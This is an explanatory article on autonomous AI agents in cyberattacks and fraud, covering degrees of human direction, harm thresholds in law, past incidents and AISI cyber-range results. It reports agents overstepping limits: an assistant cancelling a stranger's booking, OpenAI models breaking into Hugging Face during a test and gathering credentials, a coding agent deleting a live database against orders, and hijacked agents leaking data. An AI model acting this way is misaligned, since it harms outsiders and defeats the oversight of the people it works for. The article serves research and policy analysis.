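# Autonomous AI agents and society-scale harm: what they can do, and why safeguards are argued for whoever starts the attack

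## AI agents, attack campaigns and degrees of human direction

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. Besides producing text, it can run programs, visit websites, send messages and buy things. In 2026 agents became able to carry out long computer attacks with little or no human help, and some of them attacked real organisations without being asked to. This has raised the questions of how much damage agents could do and which protections make sense when the attacker may be a criminal using an agent or an agent with no criminal behind it.

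### From language model to agent

Developers turn a model into an agent by building software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls this software scaffolding. Scaffolding consists of tools and the code that connects them to the model. The tools usually include a memory, where the agent can store notes and look them up later in a long task. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a loop in which the model drafts a plan, picks a tool, uses it, looks at the result and decides on the next step, and can chain dozens of actions without human input.

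In *Building effective agents*, the AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. This makes a large difference in an attack, because a fixed script fails when it hits a problem its programmer did not foresee, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else.

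Agents can also work in parallel. One copy of a model may divide a job among other copies, or many copies may try the same job at once. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect that a single operator will be able to run hundreds or thousands of agents against different targets. They cite Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. Posting on a forum is very different from breaking into a bank, but the ratio illustrates how easily one person can run many agents.

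Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and note that the field has no standard way to measure it. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On this view, autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a modest one that does simple arithmetic unattended. The user can also be another agent that delegates work.

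In ordinary use, AI agents act less independently than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and tool use by its other customers. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent proceed without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, though experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

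These numbers come from one company, early in the year, and Claude did much of the classifying. They also reflect what ordinary users permit, and an attacker has little reason to keep the approval prompts switched on. Agents can do more than these users permit. For comparison, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

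"Autonomous" can mean that an agent acts without step-by-step direction or that it acts without any human purpose behind it, and this section distinguishes the two. An agent that runs unattended for a week is autonomous in the first sense, but it may still be doing exactly what somebody told it to do.

### What an intrusion and a fraud campaign require

A computer intrusion passes through a series of stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "cyberattack chain". The attackers choose a target and gather information about it. They look for a way in and prepare the means to use it. Once inside, they keep their access and do what they came for, such as stealing data or destroying systems. Criminals then have to turn the result into money.

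Attackers often get in through a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program that lets them compromise a computer's security. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no repair exists when the attack comes. Attackers can also get in with a stolen password instead of a flaw. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the telecommunications company Verizon in which abused credentials and exploited flaws each gave attackers entry in roughly a fifth of breaches. Third parties were involved in about thirty per cent of breaches, double the previous year's share.

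For the last stage of an attack, many criminals rely on ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them. They use it partly because it works on nearly any victim. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that attackers fell back on this generic method because studying each victim closely enough to find the most profitable attack was too expensive. Agents that can work through a victim's documents, images and recordings may make tailored attacks cheap as well. This is a forecast, and the economics could turn out differently, but the need for human labour has so far held attackers back at this stage.

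Human attackers also rely on one another's work. A security expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, said that human attackers normally buy credentials on criminal markets, share infrastructure or work with other groups. An AI system could in principle carry out every stage of an attack without this help.

A fraud campaign targets people's judgement rather than their machines. The fraudsters choose whom to approach, invent an identity or a story, make contact, win trust, obtain a payment or a password, and move the proceeds where the victim and the bank can't recover them. A long deception takes hours of conversation with each victim, and an agent can hold many of these conversations at once. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, give the example of a romance-scam agent that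 converses with hundreds of people, each of whom sees only the persona. Fluent conversation helps less with moving the proceeds, because the money still has to arrive in an account that somebody controls.

Intrusion and fraud make each other easier. Attackers can use a password obtained by deceit to enter a company's network, and they can use customer records stolen from that network to make their next deception more convincing.

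Defenders can try to stop either kind of campaign at any stage. A safeguard here means any measure that makes a harmful act by an AI system less likely, less damaging or easier to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists several. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict access to vetted users, and protect the model from theft. Another common safeguard is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses while limiting their effect on the outside world. Training a model to refuse helps when somebody makes a harmful request,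 while a sandbox, if it works, limits what the agent can reach whatever the reason for its action.

### Four degrees of human direction

Human involvement in an attack can shrink by degrees, and four of them cover most of the cases in dispute.

In an advised attack, a person takes every step against the target, and an AI system helps with information or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that state-linked groups have used models to analyse published vulnerabilities and to write code for hacking tools.

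In a delegated attack, a person orders the attack and agents carry out most of it. The standard example is a Chinese state-sponsored group's 2025 espionage campaign, in which Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

In an attack as a means, a person sets a harmless task and the agents attack someone to complete it. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, from Axios, describes a small case from Australia. A man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. Another example, which took far more skill, is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an authorised cybersecurity test.

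In an attack without a task, agents pursue a harmful aim that no one is currently instructing them to pursue, although people built them and at some time set them running. The extreme version is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026 its contributors judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this, and they noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely it is.

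| Degree | Whose goal the attack serves | Who initiates the attack | Who directs it | Who executes it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised attack | A person's, harmful | A person | A person | A person | Ordered |
| Delegated attack | A person's, harmful | A person | A person at some points, agents in between | Mostly agents | Ordered |
| Attack as a means | A person's, harmless | Agents | Agents | Agents | Unordered |
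| Attack without a task | No person's current goal | Agents | Agents | Agents | Unordered |

An ordered attack is one that a person asked for, however much of it agents carry out. An unordered attack is one that agents carry out without any person having asked for it. The distinction depends only on who initiated the attack. Initiating an attack means making the choice without which it would not happen; directing it means choosing targets and methods along the way; executing it means performing the steps. Public discussion tends to conflate the three. For example, Csernatoni and Pawlak call the 2025 espionage campaign an "autonomous hacking campaign". The phrase fairly describes how agents executed the campaign but is misleading about who wanted it.

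The boundary between an attack as a means and an attack without a task is less firm than the table suggests. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of its incident, and it reports that some agents stopped working on the tasks people had set them and gathered access and credentials for the group. Deciding when the original task no longer counts as the reason for what such an agent does is a matter of judgement. Ordered attacks can be similarly hard to classify, since a person could release agents with a harmful aim and then lose control of them, leaving the attack to continue with nobody directing it.

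Victims have difficulty making any of these distinctions. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* saw almost no observable difference between autonomous and human-directed AI at the level of single actions, such as the response to a blocked connection. According to Chocron and colleagues, the problem is that the victim sees the harmful traffic but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has the account's records but cannot see what the agent is doing to outsiders. Investigators therefore usually establish whether an attack was ordered after it has happened, if at all.

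### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Writers on AI risk more often sort harms by cause. Misuse is harm caused by a person directing an AI system to a harmful end. Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. An accident is harm that neither a person nor the system was aiming for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts more coarsely, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as those on employment.

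Shah and colleagues classify AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user does, while in misalignment the AI system does, causing harm that it knows the developer did not intend. In what they call mistakes, the system does not know that harm will follow. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The fourth group, structural risks, arises when many parties interact and no single one is at fault.

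These categories mostly fit the four degrees of human direction. Advised and delegated attacks are misuse, and an attack without a task is clearly misalignment. Attacks as a means are harder to classify. The gym case is misalignment if the assistant knew that its user would not want a stranger removed from the list, and a mistake otherwise. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they define knowing very broadly, so that it includes even a bias a model absorbed in training. This makes the misalignment category easier to apply, but it also moves many apparent mistakes into it.

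Investigators also cannot simply rely on the model's written reasoning. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of incidents of this kind, treats such reasoning as a model's account of its behaviour, not a report of its motive, because earlier research found that it can be unfaithful to the process behind the behaviour. In the study's own example, Anthropic described incidents involving its models in July 2026 as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in part because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that this reasoning was biased. The example is awkward for the usual division because the category changed with the explanation, even though the account of which system did what stayed the same.

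Hijacked agents fit badly for another reason. A browsing agent with an innocent owner might read a web page on which somebody has planted an instruction, and begin sending out private data. Chocron and colleagues class this as unintentional harm because they go by the intent of the person who deployed the agent, but whoever planted the instruction did intend the harm. By the definition above, this is an ordered attack, though the order came from a stranger. The agent's owner may still bear some responsibility for it. The same is true of unordered attacks, since someone may have been careless even if nobody asked for the attack.

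An agent that carries out a criminal's instructions does what its user intends and what its developer forbids, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whose intentions are the standard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that there is a tradeoff between reducing misalignment and preventing misuse, because many techniques that make a system follow human goals more faithfully plausibly also make it more useful to people with bad goals. They hold that some approaches can in principle avoid this tradeoff. Shah and colleagues state that their areas of risk can overlap and do not cover every risk, and they mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own model weights.

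*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events and codes who acted separately from how each event arose. In 92 records, a safety failure occurred without an adversary triggering it, and 87 of those involved real harm to a real party. The curators marked 113 records as debatable on the question of who or what had acted. Most of the incidents fall short of cyberwar. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Because the registry includes only what people chose to disclose, it can't show how often agents fail. It does show that harm without an attacker has happened many times, and that competent people with the documents in front of them are often unsure who was acting.

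Asking whether a person ordered the attack avoids some of these puzzles, because the answer depends mainly on what people told the agents to do and requires no theory of what a machine knows. The cause still matters to anyone repairing the system afterwards.

### Two claims

Two claims about AI agents are in dispute. The first is that agents could use cyberattacks or fraud to cause harm large or widespread enough to disrupt a country or a sector that many people depend on. The evidence for and against this claim comes from tests, real campaigns and the strength of the defences that agents would meet. A series of successful break-ins would not prove it, since most break-ins disrupt only their victims.

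The other claim is that safeguards are needed whether or not a person initiates the attack. This does not follow from the claim about scale. Someone could accept that agents can do damage on that scale and still hold that only criminals and hostile states will ever use them to do it, in which case safeguards aimed at malicious users would be enough. Rejecting that position requires reasons to think that attacks nobody ordered could also become serious, or that the safeguards that stop ordered attacks would not stop unordered ones.

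## What counts as harm on the scale of a society

Whether AI agents could cause society-scale harm depends partly on how much harm the term requires. Dollar thresholds range from one billion to hundreds of billions, and some definitions contain no number. An event can therefore meet one definition and fall far short of another, and some disputes about how dangerous AI agents are come from disagreement about where to set the threshold.

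### Definitions in use

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and many AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which placed the risk of human extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement sets no threshold for what counts as societal-scale, but its examples imply a very high one. Covid-19 killed millions of people and interrupted ordinary life in most countries, and no computer attack has caused harm on anything close to that scale.

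Two weeks later, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) used nearly the same phrase much more broadly. It defines societal-scale harms as harms on the scale of an entire society rather than to individual persons, but it also counts harms to individuals and groups when they are "sufficiently widespread", without saying how widespread that is. Its stories range from an algorithm that keeps innocent people out of work to a web of automated companies that uses up humanity's farmland and drinking water. A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that *TASRA* sorts risks by intent and does not explicitly consider the killing of all humans.

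Companies and legislatures have written definitions with numbers. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, sets the bar for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says there that it deliberately set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

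*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a much lower bar. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight. Because the law defines a risk rather than an event, large developers have to assess it before any harm occurs. The legislature doesn't explain either number in its findings at the head of the bill.

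The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. An amending bill, *A. 9449*, replaced this definition with California's wording, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now share one definition. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also set a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois has since adopted a virtually identical threshold and includes fraud among the acts it lists, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

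| Source | Term | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Societal-scale risk | No number | No number | No |
| Critch and Russell | Societal-scale harm | "Sufficiently widespread" | No number | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not in the definition |
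| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages | No |

The Preparedness Framework's threshold is about forty times higher than the statutes' for people and two hundred times higher for money, if "thousands" means at least two thousand people and "hundreds of billions" means at least two hundred billion dollars. Economic damage is also a broader category than property damage. It clearly includes output lost while a factory or an airline is idle, whereas a court might have to decide whether lost business counts as property damage.

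Under the laws of California and New York, a fall in the value of shares does not count as harm. Critch and Russell's example of harm without a culprit is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. These laws would not count that loss, even though it was a thousand times the statutory threshold.

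OpenAI uses both thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets its legal duties, also uses the term "severe harm" but gives the lower figures. The company explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. "Severe harm" can therefore mean quite different amounts in the two documents. The higher figure may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

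Another definition of society-scale harm is the disruption of a country or of a sector that many people depend on. This definition covers damage that nobody has put a price on, but it requires more judgement than a numerical one, since people can disagree about how long a disruption has to last and how many people have to depend on the sector.

### Past events against the thresholds

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. The Morris worm reached perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and slowed many of them until they were useless. Morris apparently meant no damage, but the program copied itself far more than he had planned. The US General Accounting Office put the cost somewhere between $100,000 and $10 million. Even the top of that range is one per cent of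 the $1 billion in the statutes, because very little depended on the internet in 1988.

In May 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and related services, and the health department later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion, so it is unclear whether the total reached $1 billion.

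The NotPetya attack followed in June 2017. Russian military intelligence planted destructive code in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the code spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The usual damage estimate of $10 billion comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired*. That is ten times the statutory threshold and at most a twentieth of the threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

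An accident in July 2024 caused harm on a scale close to NotPetya's. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The damage came from a single product that many organisations ran with deep access to their computers. An attacker who gained control of such a product could have done worse than crash those computers.

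All these totals are rough, because governments, insurers and companies count different things and some have reasons to overstate or understate the damage. But only enormous errors would change the conclusion that NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each cost more than $1 billion and far less than hundreds of billions.

Money is a poor measure of harm when the victim runs a service that other people need. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution for almost six days. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, less than half of one per cent of the statutory threshold. Drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast, and the federal government declared a regional emergency so that more fuel could move by road. Judged by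 the ransom alone, this would be a minor crime, but it disrupted the fuel supply of a large part of the country for a few days, which is at least close to society-scale harm as defined above.

The two measures agree in the case of Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine. A ransomware attack on the company in February 2024 left hospitals and pharmacies across the country struggling for weeks to bill insurers or check patients' coverage. Its owner, UnitedHealth, estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year, not counting the losses of clinics that went unpaid.

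Official cybercrime statistics leave out most of this secondary damage. The news site Security Point Break (2026) relays an FBI warning that attacks on critical infrastructure can disrupt essential services even when reported losses understate the full effect. Ransomware is not among the ten costliest types of crime for 2025 listed by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Investment fraud tops the list at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, at $3 billion.

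### Many small losses

Fraud causes very large direct losses while nearly everything keeps running. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* attributes over $17.7 billion of those losses to fraud. Ten years earlier, reported annual losses from all internet crime were about $1 billion, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

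AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that the Federal Trade Commission recorded $7.9 billion in losses from investment scams in 2025. This total and the FBI's $8.6 billion can't be added together, because each agency takes its own complaints and a victim may complain to both. AARP also cites an FBI figure of $893 million for scams linked to AI, which include those using cloned voices and faked videos as well as any carried out by agents.

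Many victims never report online crime, so the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, scales up the FBI's figures to account for them. It estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, about seven times the reported total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of victims who don't report, so it is much less reliable than the official count. Even this higher figure, which covers a full year of online crime in the world's largest economy, is below $200 billion.

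It takes surprisingly few victims to reach the statutory threshold of $1 billion. At the FBI's average loss of $20,699 per complaint, 48,312 complaints would be enough, and Americans filed about that many every two and a half weeks in 2025. Individual losses vary widely, because the FBI averages over all complaints and a minority of victims lose far more than the rest. Security Point Break reports that 12,444 people aged 60 and over reported losing more than $100,000 each, which adds up to more than $1.2 billion. Reaching $200 billion, however, would take nearly 9.7 million average losses, almost ten times the number of complaints the FBI received all year.

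Whether SB 53 would count 48,312 such losses depends mainly on the phrase "single incident", which the law leaves undefined. The law does cover theft by false pretense, which includes a good deal of fraud. No sensible reading would treat 48,312 unrelated swindlers each cheating one person as a single incident, but one piece of malicious software that empties 48,312 accounts overnight probably is one. People readily describe NotPetya as a single attack, though it had thousands of victims.

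A fraud campaign run by agents could be counted as one event or as many. Suppose one criminal runs a fleet of agents for a year, and they use the same software and the same few personas to cheat 48,312 people in separate conversations. A regulator could call this one scheme with one operator. The developer could reply that every victim heard a different story on a different day, and that the word "single" must exclude some cases. A similar dispute arose in insurance law after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center spent years in court over whether the two planes had caused one "occurrence" or two. About $3.5 billion depended on the answer.

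There is a good reason for the single-incident rule. Any popular technology will eventually contribute to a billion dollars of crime, as the telephone and email did long ago, and a threshold that every widely used model eventually crosses would not separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. But under this rule, a model could contribute to tens of billions of dollars in losses without legally posing a catastrophic risk, if the losses were spread over enough separate victims and months. New York's original wording was better on this point because it required only that the developer's use, storage or release of a model had caused or materially enabled the damage. When New York adopted California's definition, the casualty threshold fell by about half, but accumulated losses became much harder to count. A reasonable compromise would be a time limit, for instance counting all the losses to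 which one model materially contributed within a year.

A large total also does not show that a society is in trouble. The $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing in 2025 is less than a tenth of one per cent of the country's annual output. Losses like these ruin some families, but banks, shops and courts carry on as before. Fraud on this scale may well be "sufficiently widespread" to count under Critch and Russell's definition. To count under the definition based on disruption, it would also have to, for example, make people stop trusting bank transfers or telephone calls, or bring down the institutions that have to cover the losses.

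### A huge theft and a week without hospital computers

The definitions differ most on events that are large in only one respect. Suppose that hackers steal about $6 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the theft is six times its dollar threshold, whether or not it meets the statute's other conditions. It is about three per cent of $200 billion. Whether the theft disrupts a sector depends on what happens afterwards. If the exchange can repay its customers from its own reserves, the loss falls on its owners, who are fewer and usually richer than the victims of a hospital attack. If it has to freeze withdrawals, its customers may be unable to pay their own debts, and the trouble can spread to lenders and rival exchanges.

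If the hospitals of a whole country lost their computers for a week, staff would go back to paper, ambulances would drive further, and surgeons would postpone operations. Almost everyone would call this harm on the scale of a society, yet it could easily cost less than $1 billion. WannaCry affected about a third of the English health service's trusts and cost the service £92 million (about $120 million). If every trust had suffered to the same degree, the cost would have been roughly $360 million. This estimate is crude, since many of the affected trusts had only mild trouble and a longer or more severe failure would cost more. But it suggests that the cost of repairs and cancelled appointments is a poor measure of what patients lose.

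The casualty threshold fits the hospital case better, but deaths of this kind are hard to count. Patients who die during an attack were usually ill already, and investigators can rarely prove that a particular patient would have lived without it. King's College Hospital in London acknowledged in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test during the previous year's ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death. Otherwise, researchers have to look for extra deaths in large groups. Saira Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in mortality at the English hospitals that WannaCry infected. In the United States, Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

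The statutes' figure of 50 falls within that range, but the range covers six years and many separate attacks, so none of the attacks would qualify as a single incident on deaths alone. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which would include some of the harm from delayed treatment, though a late cancer diagnosis may take months to appear in records. After a nationwide failure, officials would know within a day that hospitals had stopped working normally, but they might need a year or more to find out whether the failure had killed 50 people.

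## What agents can do in cyber evaluations

Researchers can't safely test whether an agent could shut down a country's hospitals, so they use dedicated computers to measure the skills such an attack would need. Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises in spring 2024. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a well-secured simulated company network without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

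### Kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's 95 narrow tasks, which have four levels of difficulty and cover skills such as breaking cryptography and attacking websites. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts. In a later round it scored 68.6 per cent, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 per cent. Because each task isolates one skill, a high score doesn't show whether an agent can combine the skills in a long attack.

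Exploit benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains how several of them work. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and grades models on 16 ranked capabilities. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose in the target program. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. Its makers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of those flaws can lead to arbitrary code execution, so even a perfect agent would score well below 100 per cent. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find a flaw itself or move through a network after exploiting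 one.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. The agent has to plan, move from machine to machine and recover from its mistakes, which makes a range more like a real intrusion than the other tests. Specialists have to design each range, and in the spring of 2026 AISI had only two.

A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks in one number. The number is the length of the tasks the model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

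### Thirty-two steps through a company network

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network, with four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The agent starts with access to the network and meets no defenders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) points out that the designers planted a route for the agent to find.

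*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI limits the number of tokens an agent can process in each run. Tokens are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

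Agents completed more steps when they had larger token budgets. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. An attacker needs no extra skill to get this improvement, only the money for a longer run, and a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

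The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 for those 22 steps, which leaves about 8 hours for the last ten. Counting steps can therefore make an unfinished attack look closer to success than it was.

In later posts, AISI raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours without explaining the change. CAISI also uses this current figure. Both the old and new figures are estimates for the same 32-step range, not timings of people who did the work. The difference matters little here because it is less than one working day on a job of about two.

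In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, as many as the best earlier run, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the same budget. GPT-5.5 soon completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. By the summer, the best closed models were completing the range in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

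| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None | *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None | *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
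| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 | CAISI |
| Best US models, summer 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | CAISI |

With ten attempts per model, chance has a large effect on these scores. At 95 per cent confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between 7 and 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate between 26 and 88 per cent. The difference between GPT-5.5's two scores is too small to be meaningful, and the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck. The rise from 1.7 steps to 28.5 is far too large to be luck, though some of it comes from the bigger token budget.

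AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in power stations and factories. The newest models in AISI's paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Industrial systems matter more than office networks for society-scale harm because an attacker who controls a plant's equipment can interrupt the service itself. But real plants vary widely, and Cooling Tower is one small simulation without defenders.

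### How fast the time horizon has grown

AISI calculates its time horizons from the narrow tasks and requires a success rate of 80 per cent. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resembled those in the collection and the model had 2.5 million tokens for each. The institute then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, its length after t months is

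h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon's doubling time, d, was 8 months, which makes the horizon 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026 it revised d to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the yearly factor to 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take almost two years to reach eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and was already somewhat behind the leading models in hacking. Yet by the following spring, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of the six, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

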